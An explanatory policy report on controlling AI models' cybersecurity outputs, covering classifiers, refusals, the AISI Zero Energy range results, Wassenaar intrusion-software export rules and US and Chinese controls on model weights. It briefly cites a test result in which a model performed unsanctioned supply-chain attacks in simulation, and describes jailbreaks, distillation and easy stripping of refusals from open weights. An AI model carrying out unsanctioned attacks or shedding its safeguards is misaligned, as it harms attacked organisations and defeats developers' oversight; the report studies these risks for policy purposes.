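# Governing what AI models output in cybersecurity: how answers are judged, and why export controls on exploits fit them badly

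## Vulnerabilities, exploits, and the points at which an AI model can be controlled

General-purpose AI models can search software for security flaws, write code that exploits them, and write repairs, depending on what a user asks. Governments have long restricted trade in dangerous goods through item-based controls, which are rules that apply to items described on a list. Exporting a listed item requires a licence, and since 2013 the lists have covered some software for breaking into computers. AI developers mostly use output-based controls, which are rules or mechanisms that sort answers, to decide request by request which answers a model may give and to whom. An "output" is whatever a model returns to a request, whether text, code or the actions of an agent (a model that carries out a task by running commands and using tools).

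### One flaw in a shop's website

A furniture shop might let customers look up their receipts online, at web addresses that end in the receipt number. If the server checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the receipt belongs to that visitor, a customer looking at receipt 1041 can change the last digit and read a stranger's name, address and order.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability. Here it could be as simple as retyping a digit, or it could be a ten-line program that tries every number and saves what comes back. The patch is the corrected code, here one line that compares the receipt's owner with the visitor. As long as nobody who could fix the flaw knows about it, no patch exists and the flaw is called a zero-day. Once the patch is released, every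 other shop that runs the same software remains exposed until it installs the patch, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong.

Someone finds this flaw by reading the code, working out what the server checks before it returns a receipt, and noticing the missing check. They prove it by logging in as one customer and requesting another's receipt, which is already a small exploit. They fix it by adding the check where the analysis found the gap, then run the exploit again to make sure it fails. So a careful defender writes an exploit too, and an attacker who has a working one has done most of the defender's work. Their work diverges late in the process, when the attacker starts collecting strangers' receipts in bulk.

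In real software, turning a flaw in a web browser into a reliable exploit can take far more effort than repairing it, and breaking into a company usually means chaining several weaknesses together. But attackers and defenders share the early work of finding flaws, which is why people in the field call such skills dual use, meaning useful for both attack and defence. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes this point about identifying vulnerabilities. Its director, Meserole, gave the US Congress an example in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). In a 2024 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI agent both found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a common open-source database.

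The Forum's members sell these models, so they have a reason to stress the benefits, but there is also evidence from outside the industry. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes using several of them to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

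### From request to answer

Suppose a user pastes the shop's code into a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's servers, and asks it to find any flaw and write a program that proves the flaw exists.

Each request comes from an account, and the developer may know the account holder's name, employer, payment details and past requests. The developer can use this information to decide which rules apply before any system analyzes the request's text. OpenAI, for instance, applies stricter limits to accounts it rates as higher risk, so its GPT-6 Astra model refuses them a broader range of security help.

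Next, the request goes through an input classifier, a smaller automated system that decides whether to block it. If the request reaches the model, the model may still refuse it, because developers train models to refuse some kinds of help. Users try to get past a model's safeguards with prompting methods called jailbreaks. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, which is one reason to have other layers of safeguards around the model.

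If the model answers, an output classifier can check the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it, and cut it off. Automated systems or staff may later review the logs and find patterns that a check on a single message would miss. Forty questions in one evening about receipt numbers at forty different shops look suspicious, even though any one of them could pass for homework. By the time of this review, the user already has the answers, but the developer can still close the account.

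With an agent, the path from input to output becomes a loop. The model issues a command, receives the result as new input, and selects its next action. This may continue for hours, and any single command may look like routine system administration.

Developers and testers can also switch off each layer separately. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, it turned off the model's cyber classifiers to measure what the model would attempt "with no interventions" (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Such a result describes the model alone, but the public uses the model with all the layers the developer has put around it.

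### Four places to intervene

The earliest point of control is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's account checks, classifiers and logs. A developer can guard the weights, and a government can restrict their transfer, but nobody can recall them once they are public. In 2025, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models by six to ten months in AISI's internal evaluations. The lag is now four to six months, and the NCSC expects open models to match the cyber abilities of today's best during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. They could take longer, and AISI has cautioned that its comparison is not a prediction of whether open models will repeat the big jumps of spring 2026.

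A rival can also get around guarded weights by training a "student" model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. As Meserole told Congress, this can transfer the capabilities without the safeguards.

Access controls determine who may use a hosted model and on what terms. A developer can exclude some users or countries, or it can offer trusted access, which means looser safeguards for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. But an account doesn't prove who is using it. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC attributes part of the recent fall in attackers' costs to "illegal API resellers", who resell access to hosted models.

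Classifiers and the model's own refusals control the output. This is the most precise of the four forms of control, since it can allow the patch and block the program that harvests receipts. It is also the hardest to get right, because the system has to judge within seconds, often from little more than the words of the conversation. It also has to judge how much an output adds to what the user could already do with other tools, which is usually called uplift. Any textbook on web security explains the trick with the receipt numbers, so explaining it again gives an attacker almost no uplift, while finding the flaw in this particular shop's code may give a good deal. Most developers' safety policies depend on whether uplift is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that these words leave each company to use its own judgement. Amazon at least names a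 baseline for comparison, "other publicly available research or tools".

The last point of control is the finished exploit. Once it exists, it is a file like any other, and it no longer matters much whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Its holder can report the flaw to the affected organization, keep quiet about it, sell the exploit or use it. Criminal law applies to the use, and export law may apply to the sale. A patch does more than either law, because it makes the exploit useless on any system where the patch is installed.

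### Listed items and unwritten answers

An export control is a rule that requires government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. Officials publish a list of the controlled items, usually described by their technical features, and the exporter compares what it wants to send with that list. If the item is listed, whether it needs a licence depends on the destination, and often on the buyer and the intended use as well. A sale to one country may need no licence while the same sale to another does. If a licence is needed, the exporter applies for one, and an agency grants it, attaches conditions or refuses. This process depends on an identifiable person or company having the item, knowing what it does and knowing where it is going.

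The answer to the request about the shop's code meets none of those assumptions when a decision would be useful. It doesn't exist until the user asks. It changes with the wording of the request, and even the same wording can produce different code on a second try. The text of the answer doesn't settle whether it is harmful, because the shop's own engineer could run the program as a routine test and someone else could use the same program to break in. It is also not obvious whether the exporter would be the company that runs the model or the user who asked for the program and then sent it on. And an agency that takes weeks to decide on a licence cannot keep up with a service that answers in seconds.

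Export control lists and a developer's policy for its classifiers are both sets of categories written in advance, and the lists often describe whole classes of things, including things nobody has made yet. They differ in how cases are matched to those categories. Under export law, a person who knows the item and the customer does the matching before the trade, and can ask the agency when in doubt. In a hosted model, software does it for every incoming request, using partial information.

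### What the December 2026 test found

A result that AISI published on 1 December 2026 has made the question more urgent. AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had left a route in for models to find.

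The new range, Zero Energy, has no such route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to see whether models could find and exploit an attack path that nobody had planted.

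AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in twelve out of twelve runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in eleven out of eleven, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The widely quoted figures of five hours and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single fastest run.

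To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools as they went, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. No item-based control list could have included those tools beforehand, because the models made them for this one network during the run.

AISI acknowledges that the test has serious limits. It disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get either model to do. The range had automated defences but no security team watching and responding. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that such evaluations should include active defenders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that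 they in effect started as an attacker with an existing foothold. The network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, though it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks.

AISI nevertheless calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and the timing supports this. The range took five months to build, and the British AI minister said that nobody had expected a model to solve it until next year, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In June, Meserole had argued that the cyber skills of the models available then followed a long trend and should have surprised no one. Meserole may be right about the trend, but it did not help the people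 who built Zero Energy predict how long the range would go unsolved.

The attacks that organisations report are still much cruder. On 24 November the NCSC described a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise lack. For now, the controls OpenAI applies to its own service keep such attackers from doing what GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security work, and it keeps a version that refuses less often for security professionals it has vetted.

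## Export controls on intrusion software since 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, is a group of 42 states that keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and agree to control their export. The members amend the lists by consensus, normally each December, and each state then writes the changes into its own law and issues its own licences. In December 2013 they added two kinds of surveillance product: equipment for monitoring internet traffic across a whole city or country, and tools for breaking into individual phones and computers, which the list describes using a new term, "intrusion software".

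### The abuses behind the listing

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had supplied them with surveillance and censorship technology. Anderson (2015) gathered these cases with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and other groups in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar*. A British firm had offered spying software to the Egyptian government, an Italian firm had helped Syria's government with surveillance during its crackdown, and a French firm faced a judicial inquiry over alleged sales to Gaddafi's Libya.

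France and Britain drew particular criticism for allowing such exports. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), each then proposed one of the two new controls, which brought human rights into an arrangement whose stated purpose was to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms. Covington's *Wassenaar cyber-surveillance controls and US exceptionalism* (2018) notes that the cyber industry had not expected this.

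The controls were aimed at companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, whose products governments could use against dissidents (SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* names both). In July 2015, a leak of Hacking Team's internal documents revealed a client list that included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan.

### What the list covers and what it leaves out

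The definition of intrusion software has two parts, and a program must meet both. The US version appears in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports. First, the program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the machine. Second, it must either extract or alter data, or change how another program normally runs to make that program carry out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy protection and software for tracking lost devices.

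The first part of the definition excludes some programs that extract data. The ten-line program that collects receipts from the furniture shop's website is probably not intrusion software, because it doesn't hide from anything and the shop left out a check, so there is no countermeasure to defeat.

Three entries on the US list use the definition, and their numbers follow Wassenaar's. Entry 4A005 covers equipment specially designed or adapted to create intrusion software, deliver it to a target or direct it once it is there (the entry's term for directing it is "command and control"). Entry 4D004 covers software for the same purposes. Entry 4E001.c covers "technology" for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" means technical information such as designs, instructions and know-how. Supporting entries cover what a company needs to build the listed systems.

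Intrusion software itself is not a listed item, which people often miss because the term appears in every entry. British officials explained the choice in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a set of slides for exporters. Each instance of intrusion software is different, and if the list covered it, taking any infected device abroad could be an export violation. A journalist whose phone the police had secretly infected might break the law by flying abroad with it. So the members listed the equipment used to make, deliver and operate the software. The slides' examples of controlled items include penetration-testing software, which companies use to test their own networks by attacking them, and a commercial malware toolkit for police. The uncontrolled examples include malware samples, open-source testing tools and bug bounty reports, which outsiders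 send to a company for a reward.

A bare exploit therefore needs no licence under these entries, even if it is unpublished. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm this and add that information about the discovery of a vulnerability is not controlled either, so the bureau would not ask a company for the details of a zero-day before granting a licence. The main exception is exploits built for military attack, which may fall under the separate, stricter rules for munitions.

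Somewhat oddly, the list includes unpublished instructions for writing an exploit but not the finished exploit. Security researchers exchange such instructions, and their inclusion caused much of the trouble when the United States tried to put the 2013 decision into law.

### The 2015 proposal

The bureau published its draft on 20 May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence to send any of the listed items anywhere except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Officials would have favoured exports to US subsidiaries and to the governments of a few close allies, and considered most others case by case. By default, they would have refused anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities" (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine). The bureau could also have demanded source code. It said that technology for developing intrusion software included "proprietary research on the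 vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", which describes the daily work of many security researchers.

Almost 300 comments came in. Many commenters objected that the entries covered far more than their drafters had intended and would force companies to seek licences for routine defensive work. The most serious worry was that the control on technology could cripple legitimate research. To get a flaw fixed, a researcher often has to explain to a foreign manufacturer how an attack works, and that explanation might need a licence. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so a conversation between two colleagues in the same office could also require a licence. Four members of Congress pointed out that researchers often send reports to anonymous email addresses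 set up to receive them, and cannot know who will read them.

Human rights groups were in an awkward position because many had welcomed the listing. Anderson and the other signatories still wanted a rule, but a narrower one. They noted that the American draft had dropped Wassenaar's exemption for software on general sale, putting ordinary testing products such as Metasploit and Core Impact at risk. They thought the exemption would do little to help spyware vendors, whose products are expensive, have few customers and depend on the seller's continuing support. They also recalled the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when broad export restrictions on encryption left programmers with a lasting distrust of such rules.

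*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) traces part of the dispute to the fact that the listing implicitly covered vulnerabilities and exploits, which export controls had not regulated before. The US government concluded that redrafting its proposed rule would not solve the problem, so it dropped the rule and returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text.

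### The exemptions of 2017

The talks produced three changes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sets out. The original entries covered tools for the "operation" of intrusion software and for "communication with" it. One change replaced these terms with "command and control". This matters to defenders, who may need to communicate with malware to study it but seldom need to run a fleet of infected machines. Another change exempted products that only deliver ordinary software updates with the owner's permission.

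The most important change was a note that exempts technology from the control when people exchange it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for resolving it or coordinating that work.

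Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why. Two researchers who swap exploit techniques out of curiosity fall outside both, because neither is responsible for fixing anything. The note also applies only to technology, so it doesn't exempt anyone sending a listed tool. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, thought it made sense for an arms control regime to cover digital weapons, though many in the security community opposed the Arrangement on libertarian or practical grounds.

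### License Exception ACE

The United States adopted the controls in an interim rule of October 2021, which took effect on 7 March 2022, and issued a final version that May. The rule created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying for a licence. The 2015 draft would have required a licence for nearly everything. ACE allows most exports without one but still requires a licence in the cases that worry officials.

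The limits depend on the country groups that US export law uses. No one can use ACE to send anything to the embargoed countries in Group E, such as Iran and North Korea. Group D is a larger set of countries that raise security, proliferation or arms-embargo concerns, and exports to government users there generally need a licence. "Government" here includes state research institutes, anyone acting on a government's behalf, and utilities, airports and arms manufacturers in which a government holds at least a quarter of the voting shares. There are narrow exceptions for police and national incident response teams in a few places, which in 2021 were Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.

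For private users, the limits apply only in the two parts of Group D that cover national security concerns and arms embargoes, which include China and Russia. Exporters can still send listed items without a licence to US subsidiaries, banks, insurers and civilian hospitals in those countries, and to other private users for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Other exports of these items to private users there need a licence. Exporters cannot use ACE for any destination if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorisation.

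One company objected that it would now have to check whether freelance bug hunters had government ties before talking to them. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2022), the bureau agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement. It also declined to widen the disclosure and incident response definitions to cover routine sharing among researchers, saying that much of what they share, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics, was never controlled. Products with encryption fall under a different part of the list, so an exporter might have escaped the ban on knowing misuse by adding encryption to an attack tool. The bureau closed this loophole by adding the same ban to that part of the list.

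The exception has not changed since. *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulations, showed the May 2022 text still in force on 6 August 2026. The description of entry 4A005 in *Classification Details*, a June 2026 copy of the list, also matches the 2021 rule, except for added lines on listed equipment that exceeds the performance thresholds for advanced chips. Wassenaar's members continue to revise the lists, and the changes announced for 2025 included removing certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance.

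### Classifying a report, an exploit and a platform

Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a messaging app made by a private company in China. She writes a report on the flaw, then a proof-of-concept exploit that escapes the app's sandbox and runs a harmless command to prove the flaw is real. Later she builds a platform that produces variants of the exploit, sends them to chosen phones and controls those phones.

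Before looking at the entries, she has to check whether the export regulations apply at all. They don't cover published software and technology, so any of the three that she makes available for everyone to download is outside them. A researcher can therefore post a working exploit publicly without a licence but may need one to explain it privately to one person. This is partly justified because publication also tells defenders about the flaw, but the rules still depend more on whether an exploit is secret than on how dangerous it is. If she built the exploit for military use, the munitions rules come first. In this example, she has published nothing and has no military customer.

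If her report describes only where the flaw is and what it affects, no entry covers it. If it also explains how to write a working exploit, it is probably technology for developing intrusion software, under 4E001.c. Even then, it isn't controlled if she sends it to the app's manufacturer to get the flaw fixed, because that counts as vulnerability disclosure. This exclusion doesn't apply if she sends it to a broker who plans to keep the flaw secret. ACE might still allow her to send it to a private broker in Germany, provided she has no reason to expect misuse, but not to one in China.

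The exploit defeats a protective countermeasure and makes the app run instructions supplied from outside, so it meets both parts of the definition of intrusion software. Intrusion software is not itself listed, so the exploit falls under EAR99, the residual category for items that are subject to the regulations but have no specific entry. These items seldom need a licence, although sanctions and restrictions on particular buyers still apply. If she attaches notes on how to write similar exploits, she must classify them separately, in the same way as the report.

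The platform is the kind of product the drafters meant to control. She specially designed it to generate, deliver and command intrusion software, so it falls under 4D004, or under 4A005 if she sells it as equipment. If it has working encryption, as many commercial testing products do, it falls under the encryption entries instead. The table is for a platform without working encryption and covers only the intrusion software entries.

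| Item | To the Chinese manufacturer, to fix the flaw | To a private security firm in Germany | To a Chinese government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the flaw alone | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Report with instructions for an exploit | No licence: disclosure | No licence: ACE | Licence, unless for disclosure or incident response |
| Proof-of-concept exploit | No licence: unlisted | No licence: unlisted | No licence: unlisted |
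| Delivery platform | No licence if needed for disclosure: ACE | No licence: ACE | Licence |

She can also avoid exporting the platform by running it from a server in the United States. If she uses it there to test a foreign client's network with the client's permission, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat this as an export, and its regulations don't control services.

### Spyware vendors and defenders

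This system suits the companies that prompted the listing reasonably well. A spyware vendor can read the entry before it builds a product. It also has a contract and a named customer, usually a government, so a licensing officer has something to examine. Anderson and the co-signatories also valued the licensing records, from which a government can learn who is selling what to whom even if it never refuses a licence. They conceded that the controls would do nothing about vendors in countries outside Wassenaar. The controls also leave out most of the trade in bare exploits, because covering it would have meant covering infected phones and bug reports too.

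The objection to the control list is that it describes techniques defenders also use. Since 2017 this objection has been much weaker for the most urgent work, because a researcher who reports a flaw to someone who can fix it rarely needs a licence for the report or the exploit. The controls now burden people who share tools or unpublished methods before there is a particular flaw to fix, especially with colleagues in China or Russia, and freelancers who have no lawyer to tell them whether they need a licence.

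Nobody has measured that burden well. The bureau estimated that the rule would produce 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate and, despite supplying no figures, was probably right. The estimate covers only the applications, at about half an hour each and $30 an hour. It leaves out the time exporters spend working out that they don't need a licence, which is likely to be most of the cost because the rule has so many exceptions.

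### If a model wrote all three

If the researcher asks a hosted AI model for the report, the exploit and the platform, and then sends them abroad herself, their classifications don't change, because the entries depend on what an item is for, not who wrote it. But an item's purpose becomes harder to show. A company that develops an attack platform produces specifications and sales brochures. With a model, the only evidence that someone "specially designed" the code for a purpose may be a line or two in a chat. The researcher must still classify the code, though she may understand it less well than if she had written it.

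If a model running in the United States answers a user in China, whether that answer is an export, and who the exporter is, is a separate legal question. Even if it is an export, the control list would be a poor guide for a developer deciding what the model may return. A classifier that followed the entries literally would allow a working exploit, which is unlisted, and block an unpublished explanation of how to write one. A developer worried about attacks would usually want the reverse. The disclosure exemption would also be hard to apply, because it depends on whether the user is responsible for fixing the flaw, and the developer often has only the user's word for that.

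The platform changes most, because an agent may make it unnecessary. GPT-6.2 Astra built and repaired its own tools while it worked through AISI's simulated network, and a customer who can use such an agent has less reason to buy a toolkit. The model can generate intrusion software, but it is hard to call a model built for general use "specially designed" for that purpose. A version modified for attacks would come closer to the wording of 4D004.

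In its guidance, the bureau considers a human penetration tester who writes software "on the fly" during an exercise and runs it on a client's machines overseas, and concludes that running the software there is not necessarily an export. There would be a good case for treating an AI agent that did the same work from an American data centre the same way.

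## Controls on model weights in the United States and China

Governments have also tried to control the model that produces the answers. Weights fit an export control list better than answers do, because they are a file that exists before any user asks a question, the developer normally knows who has a copy, and sending a copy abroad resembles an ordinary export. The United States added weights to its list in January 2025, never enforced the entry, and deleted it in November 2026. China had proposed its own restrictions a month earlier.

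### Entry 4E091

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last week in office. Most of the rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers. It also created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of some AI models.

The entry applied to closed-weight models, whose developers don't publish the weights, if training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this number from how many chips it used and how long they ran, so nobody has to test the model or agree on what makes it dangerous. But the number is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it doesn't show whether the model is better at chemistry or at breaking into networks.

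The entry excluded published weights, however large the model, under the same principle of US export law that lets the researcher in Chicago post her exploit publicly. A developer could have put its weights on the internet without a licence, even if it needed one to send them to a single foreign laboratory. The exclusion did less harm in 2025 than it would now, because open models were then further behind the best closed ones, and a control on closed weights protects less as that gap narrows.

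Even if the government had enforced 4E091, it would not have limited the answers anyone could get from a model. A user abroad can send a question to a server in Virginia and get an answer without the weights leaving Virginia.

Industry and allied governments protested against the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would replace the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The administration then took eighteen months to repeal the text, which left companies unsure which parts still applied. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 through an order addressed to that company.

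The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim final rule took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented on it.

### The November 2026 rule on chips

The new rule is mainly about chips used remotely. A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can rent time on them in a data centre in another country. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

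"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that level. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. A data centre that takes on such a customer after the chips arrive needs a licence then. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get one.

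The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Another change makes it harder for chip factories to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order changed the term.

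None of this restricts a model's answers, and with 4E091 gone the US list has no entry for weights. The bureau mentions cyber-espionage and "targeted cyber-disruption" among the activities that advanced models could support, and it responds by limiting the computing power available to train and run them. It considers the purpose of the computing in one respect, by exempting "commercial recommender systems" such as those online shops use to suggest products.

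A lawyer might argue that a Chinese company buying an enormous number of answers from an American model has "indirect access" to computing power, which the rule also covers. Even then, whether the company needed a licence would depend on the amount of computing and where the company has its headquarters, not on whether the answers were homework help or exploits.

### China's draft catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biotechnology. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence to export the other 26.

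The ministry said the revision was routine and not aimed at any particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as part of China's competition with the United States. Both accounts can be true, since the ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001.

Rong (2026), in *Nowhere to Run: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in a Chinese magazine, sets out the main conditions for models and agents:

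| Technology | Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models offered as a service | Trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category | Prohibited |
| Large models offered as a service | Trained on "important data", a less sensitive category | Restricted |
| Core technology of large models | Any one of: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability | Restricted |
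| Agent technology | Any one of several performance levels, such as coordinating at least 60 agents at once with set speed and consistency | Restricted |
| High-performance agents | Wholly or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |

A parameter is roughly one of the weights, so the parameter count measures the file's size. The threshold for training operations is the same as in 4E091. The ranking is new and less convenient for developers, because a rival's release can move a model into or out of the top ten even if the model itself hasn't changed.

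Rong counts three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would have little effect on DeepSeek's model or on the open versions of Kimi and Qwen. The exemption would not cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

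Future open releases would be treated differently from those already public. In the United States, a developer could take its weights outside 4E091 by publishing them. Under the Chinese draft, a new release of listed technology would still count as an export but would qualify for an automatic licence. Xie and Huang (2026), in *Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of Export Technology Catalogue*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote the ministry as promising to approve applications more or less as soon as they are filed. The licensing requirement would give the ministry a record of each release and a procedure it could later make stricter.

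That is milder than some observers expected. In July, Uren (2026) predicted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing would not tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long, and that the "golden age" of such releases was ending. For now, however, the draft gives open releases an easier route than many private transfers.

### Transfers, hosted access and registration

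The ministry would treat a Chinese company's foreign business as an export if it moved restricted technology from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count. The company could get an automatic licence to install the model in its own cloud abroad. Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model) would not count as exporting the model's technology.

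If a user in Germany asked a restricted model in China for a working exploit, the draft's entry on large models, including its size thresholds, would not apply to the answer. The developer might still refuse the request, and other Chinese laws might apply.

Ownership matters in the Chinese system partly because of Manus, a company that built a popular AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. Rong describes the case as a major push towards the new controls.

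A temporary registration duty has applied since the day of the announcement. A company must register before exporting any technology in the draft if it is transferring ownership abroad, licensing the technology for use abroad, or coming under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other situations by notice. The company must report who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. The duty also covers exports already under way but not complete.

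Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is Going On with "China's AI Ban"?* (2026), a state-media commentary, reported a week later that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. The commentary was meant to calm the market, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a harder case. Public comment closed on 15 November. The registration duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect, and the announcement gives no date for that catalogue.

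### The entries on hacking

Two of the proposed entries deal directly with hacking. One would prohibit the export of technology for AI-driven "generation and mutation" of malicious code, and the other would restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. The ministry says in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Catalogue Revision* (2026) that attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it would be dangerous in the hands of non-state groups.

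This division resembles the one Wassenaar's members made in 2013, when they listed the tools for generating intrusion software but not the software itself. The ministry also says that the controls don't cover products made with the listed technologies. Applied literally, the controls would prohibit exporting a malware generator and leave the malware it produces to other laws.

The distinction between finding flaws and attacking them is sensible for specialised products, such as a scanner that looks for missing checks in a shop's website and a program that keeps rewriting a virus to escape detection. A general-purpose model may do both, even if its developer designed it for neither. If the final entries cover any model with these abilities, they could prohibit the export of many leading models. Entries that cover only systems built for the purpose will miss general models that do the same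 work on request.

### Downloaded weights

Output-based control depends on the developer running the model on its own servers. When a new jailbreak appears, the developer can then change the classifier for every user the same day.

When someone downloads a model's weights, the only safeguards that remain are the refusals trained into the model, and people can remove those too. Uren cites research from May 2026 that found removing them to be quick and easy. If the developer discovers a month later that the model is better at attacks than it appeared in testing, the developer can publish a safer version, but the old one stays in use.

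The same independence is useful to defenders. When hosted models' safeguards hindered Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in this July, the company switched to a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, which also let it keep sensitive data there.

Some control is still possible after an open-weight model is released. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can check accounts and run classifiers just as a developer can. But users can move to a less strict host or download the weights themselves. Controls are more dependable before publication, when the developer can still test the model, delay releasing the weights or change what the model learns.

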